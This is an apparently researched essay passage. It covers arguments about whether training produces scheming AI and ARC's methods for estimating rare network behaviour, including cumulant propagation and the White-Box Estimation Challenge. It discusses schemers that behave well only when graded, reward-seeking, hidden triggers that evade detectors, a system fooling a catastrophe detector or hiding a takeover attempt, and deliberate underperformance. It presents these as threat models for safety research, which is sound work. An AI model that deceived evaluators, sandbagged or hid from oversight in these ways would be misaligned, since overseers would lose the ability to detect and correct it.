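Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with the argument about generalization. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are useless on new problems, but the network learned to add. Networks can also learn functions that fail on new problems. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their examples and fail on new ones, and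 these scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Their parameters were often close to those of an ordinary network that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should give all of them the same probability. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same objection using Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line drawn across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if one picks both ends of the line at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the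 line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

A commenter on that post replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities on almost any reasonable way of counting. The post's writer answered that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly because they are useful. The writer still accepts that a count is some evidence, but gives it less weight the less the count reflects how developers actually train AI systems.

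### What to count

Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that a counting argument should count the programs or parameter settings that produce functions, rather than the functions themselves. Suppose every network corresponds to a program of 1,000 bits, a general rule takes 100 bits, and a table of the training examples takes 500. The remaining bits can take any value, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs contain the rule and only 2⁵⁰⁰ contain the table. The programs with the table can behave in many more ways on new inputs, but the programs with the rule outnumber them by 2⁴⁰⁰ to 1.

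This count correctly predicts that networks generalize, and it matches what Valle Pérez and colleagues measured, so the failure of the argument about functions doesn't discredit every counting argument. The next question is what the better count implies about scheming.

Suppose it takes h bits to specify the goal that the makers intended. A schemer can have any goal, so those h bits are free, but it needs d extra bits for long-term planning and deception. For every program with the intended goal there are then

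2^(h − d)

schemers. If h is 30 and d is 20, schemers outnumber the others by about 1,000 to 1. If d is 40, the others outnumber schemers by 1,000 to 1. This version of the argument survives the comparison with generalization, but it doesn't say whether scheming is likely until somebody supplies h and d, and nobody has measured either.

Both sides have reasons for the values of d and h they expect. A powerful system may need to plan and to understand deception anyway, in which case d is small. But a system that has learned human language already has a concept of helpfulness, so h could be small too. Deception also takes extra computation every time, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply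 when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with something.

Program length may also be the wrong measure of simplicity. Belrose would be "shocked" if the bias of neural networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The experiments on small networks don't settle this, because Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several other measures of simplicity also predicted which functions were common.

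The hazy argument still holds in a weaker sense. Belrose and Pope say that it would also have led people to give substantial weight to the idea that large networks can't generalize. But that would have been reasonable for someone who knew nothing about how such networks behave, even though they do generalize. The hazy argument gives no way to determine whether "substantial" means 5% or 50%.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising on its own in future systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to the counting argument can't support a figure that low, because it only undercuts a reason to expect scheming. Someone who would put the chance at 10% without any counting argument would need separate evidence to reach 0.1%, evidence about 110 times as likely if training doesn't produce schemers as if it does. Their points about what networks tend to learn are such evidence,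 but nobody has shown that they are nearly that strong.

### Why good test results don't settle it

The success of deep learning is strong evidence against the counting argument that gives every function equal weight, because a network that memorizes its training examples fails on new ones. A schemer would still pass tests, since it behaves well whenever it expects to be graded, so this success is only weak evidence about whether a capable system that does well in tests is honest.

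A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI player to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Putting the coin somewhere else in only a few percent of the training games fixed the problem. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those games, so the result is encouraging evidence that a little variety in training can produce the intended goal.

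Moving the coin worked because a player that only goes right then gets a different score from one that fetches the coin. But a schemer and an honest system can get the same score in every game, however varied the games are. The player in the experiment was also far too simple to scheme.

### What reinforcement learning might favour

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A system trained this way might come to seek high scores for their own sake, whereas a schemer seeks them as a means to something else. Both could do well in training without sharing their makers' aims.

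One hypothesis is that more varied training favours reward-seeking, because a system that works out what the grader rewards can succeed in every environment.

A simplified example shows why this could happen. Suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds, and each round in which a strategy succeeds makes it 1% more common relative to the alternatives. If all the rounds take place in one environment, a trick that works only there becomes about 21,000 times as common (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick succeeds in only ten rounds and becomes about 1.1 times as common. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards still succeeds in all 1,000 rounds and becomes about 21,000 times as common.

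Variety in training fixed the player that always went right, but by this reasoning it could also encourage reward-seeking. Honestly doing what users want works in many environments too, so which strategy spreads faster depends on how often graders give high scores for things users wouldn't want.

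## Telling a real explanation from a convenient one

Researchers repaired the counting argument when they already knew that neural networks generalize. One way to test an explanation found in hindsight is to compare how much it assumes with how much surprise it removes.

### Counting surprise in bits

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A coin landing heads carries one bit, and ten heads in a row carry ten. Christiano and colleagues suggest a first formula for the quality of an explanation:

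log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|.

Here φ is the surprising result, π is the explanation, Ẽ(φ, π) is the probability of the result after a heuristic estimator takes the explanation into account, and |π| is the length of the explanation. The first term is zero if the explanation makes the result certain, and negative if some surprise remains. The second term subtracts the explanation's length as a measure of its own surprise, as if every step could have failed. This is crude because many steps in an argument are unsurprising, and Christiano and colleagues expect a better formula to replace it.

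Even the crude version of the score shows why checking every case explains nothing. Suppose a circuit with 8 inputs outputs 1 for all 256 input combinations. If each output were a coin toss, the chance of this would be 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the result has 256 bits of surprise. Trying all 256 combinations proves the result and reduces the remaining surprise to zero. But the proof has 256 steps, each of which could have come out the other way, so the score is −256 with or without the proof.

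ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a circuit like this. The 8 inputs go into a top half with 7 AND and OR gates and again into a bottom half with 7 more. A final OR gate joins the halves, and some of the wires have a NOT, which swaps 0 and 1. The total surprise is the amount an explanation brings in plus the amount it leaves:

| What the explanation mentions | Bits brought in | Bits left | Total |
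|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final gate could have been an AND, so it takes one bit to specify that it is an OR. An OR gate outputs 1 for three of its four inputs, so each of the 256 outputs then carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits.

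The next pattern involves the 15 pairs that match each wire in the top half with its partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT, and in the later layers either both have one or neither does. Specifying these 15 coincidences takes 15 bits. They make the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability that the final gate outputs 1 from 75% to about 78%. This saves 15.08 bits, only 0.08 more than the pattern takes to specify.

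That part of the explanation becomes useful once someone also notices that every AND in the top half is paired with an OR in the bottom half, and every OR with an AND. Specifying this takes 7 bits, one for each pair. Together, the two observations show that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of the two outputs is always 1 and no surprise is left. A true part of an explanation can therefore look worthless until someone finds the part that goes with it.

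To decide when to stop looking, ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that produced the result. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and then built the bottom half as its negation. About one in 2²³ random circuits with this layout, or one in 8.4 million, would fit the pattern by chance, so the selection amounts to 23 bits. The explanation's total is also 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a lower one. ARC's *AlgZoo* uses the same standard to define full understanding of a trained network. If a network has only memorized a list of facts, the list is a good enough explanation unless somebody finds one with a lower total.

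These bit counts depend on what else one thinks the circuit could have been. Counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that AND and OR were the only options and equally likely. If one must also specify which of the 15 gates it is, the count rises by 3.9 bits. Nobody has a general rule for choosing the alternatives, and the choice is much less obvious for a historical event than for a circuit.

The amount of data also limits how elaborate an explanation should be. Suppose somebody has tried only 40 of the 256 combinations and got a 1 each time. The final OR gate alone gives a total of 1 + 40 × 0.415 = 17.6 bits, less than the 23 bits for the full pattern. The full pattern has the lower total only once at least 54 combinations have been tried.

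### Knowing that there is a reason, and knowing the reason

If a circuit outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs, that is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues consider this more convincing than a heuristic argument, because no overlooked consideration could undermine it. The test suggests that something about the circuit causes the result, but it doesn't reveal what. The result would be the same if someone had rewired the circuit to give the same outputs in a way nobody could follow.

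The difference matters when something changes. Someone who knows that the bottom half of ARC's circuit is the negation of the top half can work out what happens if an engineer replaces an AND in the top half with an OR. The circuit will still always output 1 if the engineer also makes the opposite replacement in the bottom half, but otherwise it may not. Someone who has only the 1,000 results has to test the new circuit from scratch.

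A researcher at ARC uses an example to show how inductive and deductive reasoning lead to different estimates from the same data. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose somebody checks 20 numbers and finds that 8 score +1 and 12 score −1, for a total of −4. Someone reasoning inductively, by sampling, assumes that the other numbers resemble these and divides −4 by 20 to get −0.2. Someone reasoning deductively presumes that the scores average zero and are unrelated, so the 20 results are no guide to the rest. The expected total is then still −4, and dividing it by 2³⁰ gives an average of about −0.000000004.

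If the scores leaned heavily towards −1, a larger sample would soon show it, but the deductive estimate would stay wrong until somebody found the reason.

Sampling works only if the 20 numbers are typical of the rest, so it matters how someone chose them. In the deductive calculation, each score is one term of the sum and has the same effect no matter who picked it or why, which makes deductive estimates easy to manipulate.

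### True arguments, selected to mislead

A valid argument can make an estimate worse, as in the earlier example of three quantities that are each +1 or −1. The error grows with the number of quantities. Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, each equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01. The total will usually be within 2 of zero, but an advocate who reveals only the positive terms can raise a listener's estimate to about 50 without saying anything false.

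With infinitely many terms there is no limit at all. Christiano and colleagues consider sums such as

X = f(1)/1^(2/3) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + …,

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The terms mostly cancel, and X is usually within 4 of zero. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, however. Those among the first 300,000 terms already come to about 100. An advocate can reach any target by revealing positive terms until the estimate passes it, then negative terms until it falls below, and so on. Because the terms keep shrinking, the estimate settles on the target.

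Even a debate between two honest people can fail to correct this. Suppose each f(x) is now +2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so the average is still zero. The debaters take turns revealing one term at a time, each starting with the largest terms that help their side.

| Rounds | Terms revealed for a high total | Terms revealed for a low total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.5 | −21.0 | 5.5 |
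| 1 million | 286 | −227 | 59 |
| 1 billion | 2,880 | −2,290 | 590 |

The true total is almost certainly between −10 and 10, yet the estimate grows forever. The sum contains about two −1s for every +2, but debaters who take equal turns reveal only one −1 for every +2. Giving the second debater twice as many turns would solve the problem, but the organiser would need to know the proportions in advance. A debate about AI risk could go wrong in the same way if one side has a few dramatic arguments and the other has many small ones.

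Knowing limits for the answer doesn't help either. Suppose that any total above 1 counts as 1, and any total below −1 counts as −1. An advocate who reveals positive terms adding up to 100 pushes the estimate above 0.99, since the unseen terms are very unlikely to cancel that much. An opponent can then reveal negative terms adding up to −200 and push it below −0.99, and the two can keep alternating like this indefinitely.

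Christiano and colleagues conclude that anyone who hears arguments from an untrusted source needs reasonable beliefs about how the source selected them. If a person looked for the strongest argument on one side, their failure to find a stronger one is also evidence. For example, suppose 100 quantities are each +1 or −1, and an advocate reveals every +1 and stops after 30. Counting only the revealed quantities gives an estimate of +30, but the other 70 must all be −1, so the true sum is −40.

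A heuristic estimator can't make this correction, because it receives only the arguments, not information about how someone chose them. Christiano and colleagues still think its estimates are reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and that the failure to converge affects only badly behaved quantities like these sums. If it also affected ordinary quantities, they say, it would call into question the project of formalizing heuristic arguments.

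### Ad hoc rescue

People who explain their own failures have a motive to select too. Chemists once thought that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. When metals were found to gain weight as they burn, some defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. *The paradox of predictivism* treats a rescue of phlogiston theory as a typical ad hoc hypothesis, one added only to save a theory from an awkward fact. In surprise accounting, this is like checking every case. Each awkward fact gets its own assumption, which moves the surprise from the result to the explanation without changing the total.

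The philosopher Imre Lakatos, in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), accepted that scientists protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. He called a research programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain facts already known.

Under a strict version of this rule, a theory would get no credit for explaining anything already known. According to *State of the field*, even philosophers who give extra weight to predictions now mostly agree that known facts provide some support. John Worrall argues that this depends on whether the theory needs an assumption tailored to the fact. Astronomers had known since antiquity that planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards. Copernicus's theory needs no such assumption to explain this, because a planet appears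 to reverse whenever the Earth overtakes it or it overtakes the Earth.

The no-coincidence principle could itself become a core that its supporters protect by saying, whenever a search for a reason fails, that the reason exists but nobody has found it yet. ARC's own research provides a small test. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* predicted significant progress within six months on how to check whether an AI system's behaviour in a particular case has the same cause as its usual behaviour. The ARC researcher who gave the example about prime factors later wrote that nobody had turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and that work on it was mostly on hold.

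Christiano's reason in *Returning to ARC* (2026) is that the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all. ARC didn't invent this reason afterwards, because the earlier post had already described finding explanations as the most likely place for the plan to fail. But the reason explains only ARC's decision to put the other problem aside, not the overoptimistic forecast.

Christiano also makes new predictions that could fail. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if the approach doesn't work, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but puts the chance that we can feasibly find explanations for neural networks below 50%. A failure would mostly count against the second claim. The first is much harder to test, because it could still be true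 after almost any number of failed searches.

### The Olympiad forecast

The same tests apply to explanations of why the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. One explanation in hindsight is that they couldn't have foreseen reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024.

A 2.3% event has 5.4 bits of surprise, so the explanation helps only if its own surprise, plus the surprise it leaves unexplained, comes to less than that. Suppose a well-informed person in 2022 would have given such models a 10% chance of arriving in time, and AI a 50% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard if they did. The explanation then adds 3.3 bits of its own and leaves 1 bit unexplained, for a total of 4.3. With chances of 5% and 30%, the total is 6.1 bits, which is worse than having no explanation.

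The first pair of numbers saves a bit only because it implies at least a 5% chance of the gold-medal result, more than twice the superforecasters' figure. If they had considered a breakthrough like this and allowed for it consistently, the total couldn't fall below 5.4 bits, because the breakthrough and the result together can't be more likely than the result alone. The explanation therefore works only if they overlooked or underrated the chance of a breakthrough; otherwise, they may have been unlucky.

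How the question was chosen matters here too. Picking out one of the tournament's 38 resolved questions takes log₂ 38, or 5.2 bits. If someone chose this question because its result was so surprising, those 5.2 bits account for nearly all of the surprise, and a single miss of this size hardly needs an explanation.

The explanation does better on new predictions. If reasoning models made the difference, scores on many other tests should have started to rise faster when companies adopted those models. Epoch AI's index did start rising faster in April 2024, and this counts in favour of the explanation because the index wasn't used to devise it. But that date is about five months too early. A defender could say that the estimated date is imprecise, which Epoch AI's data can confirm or refute. Saying that companies already had secret reasoning models would be closer to an ad hoc rescue, since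 unreleased models couldn't have raised the published scores.

The arrival of reasoning models can't explain why the forecasts Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 were too low, because those results came in before anyone had released such a model. The explanation also implies that forecasters who knew about reasoning models should have stopped underestimating AI. Forecasts of 2025's benchmark scores fit this, since they came close on several benchmarks. Experts who predicted results on a hard programming test in late 2025 were again too low, though that test was too small to show much. Reasoning models therefore explain why progress sped up in 2024 better than they explain why forecasters have so often expected too little.

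## Testing explanations on neural networks

Surprise accounting works on a circuit with 15 gates but is hard to apply to a neural network with billions of parameters. In 2025 ARC adopted a test whose result is easier to measure. Anyone who has explained a network should be able to predict its average output at least as accurately as someone who uses the same computation to run it on random inputs.

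### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* states the idea as a conjecture. Suppose one run of a network takes time T and the network's outputs on random inputs have variance σ². Averaging the outputs of 1/ε² runs takes time T/ε² and gives an expected squared error of ε²σ². For example, if the output is 0 or 1 equally often, σ² is 0.25, and 10,000 runs give a typical error of √(0.25/10,000), or 0.005.

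According to the matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation that lets a heuristic estimator do as well as random sampling in about the same time. The explanation can be longer than the network's list of parameters by at most a fixed factor. The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning it works out the answer from the network's structure without assuming that the inputs it has tried are typical of the rest. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle in general.

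ARC illustrates the idea with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50% for how often the circuit outputs 1, but the true figure is 49%, which about 10,000 random samples would reveal. If the difference arises because some gates share inputs, an explanation can describe how. But if only the first 10 bits affect the output, the circuit may just happen to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, with no further reason. The explanation then only has to identify those 10 bits, and the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations to get the exact answer.

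If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check 512 different combinations and assume that half of the others give a 1. Its expected squared error is 512 × 0.25/1,024², or about 0.00012, compared with 0.25/512, or about 0.00049, for random sampling. Knowing the structure reduces the error only by a factor of four here. ARC therefore aims to match sampling in every case, and expects a method that does so to beat sampling easily on networks with a lot of structure.

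One could satisfy this version of the principle trivially by writing the average output into the explanation. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires estimates that are accurate on average over random contexts. A 100-bit context gives 2¹⁰⁰ averages, too many to write down.

An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. In a more practical version of the principle, a second program follows every step of a network's training and builds the explanation as it goes, taking about as long as the training itself. ARC considers doubling the cost of training well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

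### Rare, dangerous behaviour

Suppose developers have a detector for catastrophic outputs from an AI system, and they want to train the system to produce them as rarely as possible. If a million test runs produce none, the probability of a catastrophic output could still be one in ten million per run, which would mean about a hundred catastrophes in a billion uses.

In ARC's example, the detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

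10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knows that the three conditions are independent can estimate the probability of each with about a million runs, three million in all, and multiply the results.

The estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three hold at once. Each condition then holds for 1.001 inputs in a million instead of one, a difference that a few million runs can't detect. But the true probability of a catastrophe is about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. An explanation used for safety has to rule out such a trigger or allow for it.

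The detector may also be wrong, and a system cleverer than the detector could learn to fool it. ARC treats this as a separate problem.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main method estimates a network's average output without running the network at all. Christiano and colleagues introduced it in their 2022 paper as cumulant propagation. Cumulants measure how quantities vary, separately and together. The cumulant of one quantity, κ(X), is its mean. The cumulant of two, κ(X, Y), is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to be high at the same time. For any X and Y,

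E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y).

Setting the covariance to zero is the presumption of independence.

Third cumulants measure relations among three variables that don't show up in any pair of them. Let X and Y be independent fair coin tosses with values +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. All the means and covariances are zero, so an estimate based only on them puts the average of XYZ at 0. But XYZ is always 1, and including the third cumulant κ(X, Y, Z), which equals 1, corrects the estimate.

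In the networks ARC studies, each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds them up, and replaces a negative total with zero (the ReLU function). The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. The inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so every other cumulant is zero.
2. Calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step needs no further approximation. For example, the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means.
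3. Estimate the cumulants after the ReLU, setting any that the algorithm doesn't track to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and read off the mean at the output.

The third step needs more than the means. If a unit's weighted sum has mean 0 and variance 1, applying the ReLU to the mean gives 0, but the average after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If two such sums have covariance ρ, their covariance after the ReLU is

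ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + smaller terms.

In a layer of 256 units, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√256, or 1/16, so the later terms hardly matter.

These formulas are exact only for normally distributed sums. After the first layer the sums are no longer exactly normal, and their third and higher cumulants measure how far they are from normal. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K. A sum of many weakly related terms is close to normal, so the method works best when layers are wide.

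Setting the untracked cumulants to zero can also give impossible answers. Suppose X is 3 with probability 90% and −7 with probability 10%. Its first four cumulants are 2, 9, −72 and 414, and the average of X⁴ is

κ₁⁴ + 6κ₁²κ₂ + 3κ₂² + 4κ₁κ₃ + κ₄ = 16 + 216 + 243 − 576 + 414 = 313.

An algorithm that stops at the third cumulant leaves out the 414 and gets −101. This can't be right, because X⁴ is the square of X², and the average of a square is never negative. Stopping at the second cumulant gives 475, which is closer to the truth, so adding correct information about the third cumulant makes the estimate worse.

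### Wide random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the method on networks with random weights. They varied the width from 4 to 256 units, the number of hidden layers (those between the input and the output) from 2 to 12, and the highest order of cumulant from 1 to 4. They used five random seeds for each setting and calculated the true averages by running the networks on about 17 billion random inputs.

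In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. A standard improvement on sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would, reduced sampling's error by a factor of 1 to 10.

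Wu and colleagues also proved that for a fixed number of layers, the best algorithm beats sampling once the width n is large enough. To reach a small squared error ε², it needs on the order of n/ε² operations, while sampling needs n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they expect it to extend to others such as ReLU, which they used in the experiments.

The method has to handle certain cumulants separately. In a wide network, the covariance between two different units is small but a unit's covariance with itself is not, so without this step the neglected terms wouldn't shrink as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed their adjustments for this problem, the error stopped falling with width. The full algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because its code is not optimised for the hardware.

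To test the algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a switch that outputs 1 only when its input is above 3. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For probabilities of around 2 in a million, its typical error was under 30% of the true value. That many random runs would have only a 1% chance of producing such an event, and a single occurrence would give an estimate about 100 times too high. The algorithm beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities fell to about 2 in 100 million.

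In earlier work at ARC, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models. One searched for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrected the estimate for having searched. Another fitted a probability distribution to values inside the model and extended it to the rare cases. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, reports that methods using the model's internals beat naive sampling. The team then moved to random networks, where the theory is simpler.

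The eventual aim is to train networks on such estimates. A very rare dangerous event may never occur during ordinary training, which then does nothing to prevent it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that training on a mechanistic estimate could make such an event less likely even if it has never happened. In a first trial, Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

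### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and the contest host AIcrowd opened a competition to improve on these algorithms, and later offered $150,000 in prizes. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed limit on arithmetic. They may use any method, including sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

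Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The following scores are roughly the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, so lower is better:

| Method in Phase 1 | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 6.47 |
| Fixed, evenly spread inputs | 1.55 |
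| Evenly spread inputs, corrected with a cumulant calculation | 0.91 |
| A purely mechanistic entry based on cumulants | 16.5 |

The first two scores come from *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026). The others come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of published methods. Many strong entrants published nothing. The organisers also removed two entries from the top of the public ranking, and no published technique could explain those entries' scores.

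Cumulants can help even when they do badly on their own. The corrected entry compared a cumulant calculation with sampled results at layer 9 and used the difference to adjust its final estimate, which reduced the squared error by about 18%. The purely mechanistic entry had a 77% lower error than the third-order method of Wu and colleagues, but its error was still about eight times the error from using evenly spread inputs on the same networks.

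These entries also show why "mechanistic" needs a better definition. ARC suggests that not using random sampling is a rough sign that a method is mechanistic. But a method that tests a fixed set of evenly spread inputs uses no randomness and still assumes that those inputs represent the rest.

The number of layers probably explains much of the result. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

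c(L/n)ᴷ,

where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and c depends only on K. In the four-layer networks where their method did well, L/n was 1/64, but in Phase 1 it was 1/8. With K = 3, that raises the limit by a factor of 8³, or 512.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks to 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, which brings the ratio of depth to width, L/n, back to 1/64. The budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs per network, as in Phase 1. AIcrowd chose the new shape to make cumulant methods more competitive, so their success in Phase 2 would be weak evidence that they can handle deep networks.

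Phase 2 closed to entries on 17 October. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), takes three quarters of each estimate from covariance propagation and a quarter from sampling. It scored about 25% below its baseline on 100 public test networks. Blending helps when the two methods make unrelated errors. For example, if sampling has three times the squared error of propagation, the blend has 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75 times the squared error of propagation alone.

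### Trained networks

The algorithm relies on the weights being random, but safety estimates are needed for trained networks, not random ones. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter more than all the low-order ones. ARC hopes to give the estimator a list of the cumulants to track and to update that list at every step of training. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The rule for updating the list would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

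In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last layer of weights. The explanation could hold the information the estimator needed, but ARC had found an efficient way to calculate the answer from it only when the hidden layer was extremely wide.

After returning to ARC in 2026, Christiano wrote in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that the group could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He added that explaining those in its AlgZoo collection would be "a huge milestone". A reader replied that their own software calculates the exact accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo network from its weights, but the reader had not made the code public.

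Christiano describes the work as a backup plan. He puts the chance that existing safety methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20% to 30%. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of a takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, a small reduction, but one he thinks few other projects of the same size could match.

When asked what success would look like, Christiano gave the example of a chess program. A good explanation would make it possible to predict how often the program beats another from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. If the program sometimes decided not to play well, its predicted chance of winning those games would fall, even though the explanation contains no concept of "trying".

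For a more powerful system, developers could estimate the probability that an investigation of some incident would find something terribly wrong. The estimate should rise sharply if the system began a takeover attempt. Christiano acknowledges that this method would fail if the system could hide the attempt from any investigation.

### Doubts about the programme

A former ARC intern doubted that statistical and logical reasoning belong in a single theory. A quarter of whole numbers are multiples of 4 and a sixth are multiples of 6, so presuming independence suggests that 1/24 are multiples of both. The true share is 1/12, because every multiple of 4 or 6 is even. Among even numbers, half are multiples of 4 and a third are multiples of 6, and these properties are independent, so the share of all whole numbers is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12. The intern considered the step about even numbers ordinary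 logic and the multiplication ordinary statistics, and saw no sign of a deeper theory that combines them.

The intern later withdrew part of this criticism because of the no-coincidence principle. If every surprising behaviour of a circuit has a reason, a complete account of the possible reasons must include both proofs and probabilistic arguments. For example, one part of a circuit may always output 0 because it checks cases of a true theorem, while another part almost never outputs a hundred zeros because it scrambles its input. Explaining the whole circuit then requires a proof for the first part and a probabilistic argument for the second.

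The intern still expects the most ambitious versions of the principle to fail. Some true statements have no proof, and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone who lacks the secret key. Building the explanation during training partly addresses the second problem, because a program that follows the training can record information hard to recover from the finished network. But this helps only if the program can keep up with the training.

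David Matolcsi worked at ARC for 15 months and then wrote three posts criticizing its plan. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends these posts. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he concludes that either the research direction is fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstands some of its basics.

Matolcsi thinks good estimates of very low probabilities are extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to get, but that experiments with much simpler tools could improve training against rare failures. An ARC researcher replied that the strongest argument for the research doesn't depend on the overall plan Matolcsi criticises.

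*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also discusses what counts as a finished explanation. ARC accepts that some facts about a network have no explanation, and Matolcsi sees no clear line between those facts and the ones that still need explaining. In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that ARC now had clearer and more falsifiable answers to most of Matolcsi's questions.

The matching sampling principle is one such answer. In the example of the circuit that depends on ten bits, the explanation can leave out why the output is 1 for 49% of the combinations, because the estimator has time to check them. If an estimator does worse than sampling, its explanation has left out structure that matters. This test lets ARC recognise an incomplete explanation, but it doesn't resolve Matolcsi's doubt that a complete one can be found for events too rare to sample.

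## Explaining forecasters' errors and disagreements

Researchers cannot inspect a forecaster's judgement the way they can read every weight in a neural network. They can instead ask forecasters for their reasons, bring together people who disagree, or look for patterns in hundreds of past errors.

The most thorough attempt to explain disagreement about AI risk took place in April and May 2023, after experts and superforecasters in the XPT had failed to persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

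### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute picked 22 people because their estimates of AI risk were far apart, so the gap between them doesn't show how much experts in general disagree. The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and nine of them were superforecasters. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

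The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, where the two had to summarise each other's views.

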